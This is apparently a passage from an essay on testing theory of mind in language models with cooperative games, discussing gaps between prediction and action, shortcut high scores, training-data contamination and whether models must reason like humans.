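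Falcon nearly always predicted the next move correctly when asked, but then played as if it could not predict it. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between reporting what a director sees and moving the right block. A zero for action and a high score for prediction are much more informative together than either is alone, because they locate the failure in how the model uses its knowledge.

The experiments with candles suggest that people don't always act on what they know about another person's view. Listeners who had just hidden an object from the director still reached for it on 20% of the test trials. Riemer and colleagues may therefore overestimate people when they think that testing prediction is enough because people apply the same reasoning when they act. The gap between what they knew and what they did was far wider in these models, which are now several generations old.

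Their definition also avoids some of the dispute about competence because it requires a model only to respond well to what its partner does, not to represent its partner's mind. That is the relevant measure for someone who wants to know whether a model will hand over the right cup. It doesn't explain why a model failed, which a psychologist would want to know, and a model could lose points by misunderstanding the rules as easily as by ignoring its opponent.

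### High scores

A high score needs the same scrutiny, mainly to check whether a model could have earned it without the ability being tested. Claude 1.3 led clembench's reference game in 2023 while mostly repeating one description. Some of Mayn and Demberg's participants chose correctly because the object looked like the message.

A model can also score high because it has seen the test, which is rarely a concern with people. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched people on stories about false beliefs and beat them on questions about irony and other non-literal language, but the stories came from earlier studies that were probably in its training data. Models that pass the original version of a well-known test don't always pass a reworded one. The obvious check is to test models on new scenes with the same logic, although Ullman warns that publishing a program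 that generates them would let developers train on its output.

Ullman goes further, arguing that even a model that passed every variation might lack theory of mind. He thinks the tests would still be valid for children, because we have independent reasons to think that children's minds work like ours and because children learn from far less text. Millière and Rathkopf reject the demand that a model work the way humans do. A model that learned a general method of addition different from the human one could still add, whereas one that had only memorised sums would fail on new numbers. They judge a method by whether it works in new cases. That seems the better standard, because it gives researchers something to test next, while no result from a game could establish human-like processing.

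GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect record in the study by Guo and colleagues does not establish that the model considered where the director was. In all 160 main scenes, the partition hides the largest block from the director, so a model that always ignored whatever was behind the partition would choose correctly every time. The control in which Zhang and colleagues moved the director to the model's side of the table would detect this rule, because the director can then see the block behind the partition, which becomes the right answer.
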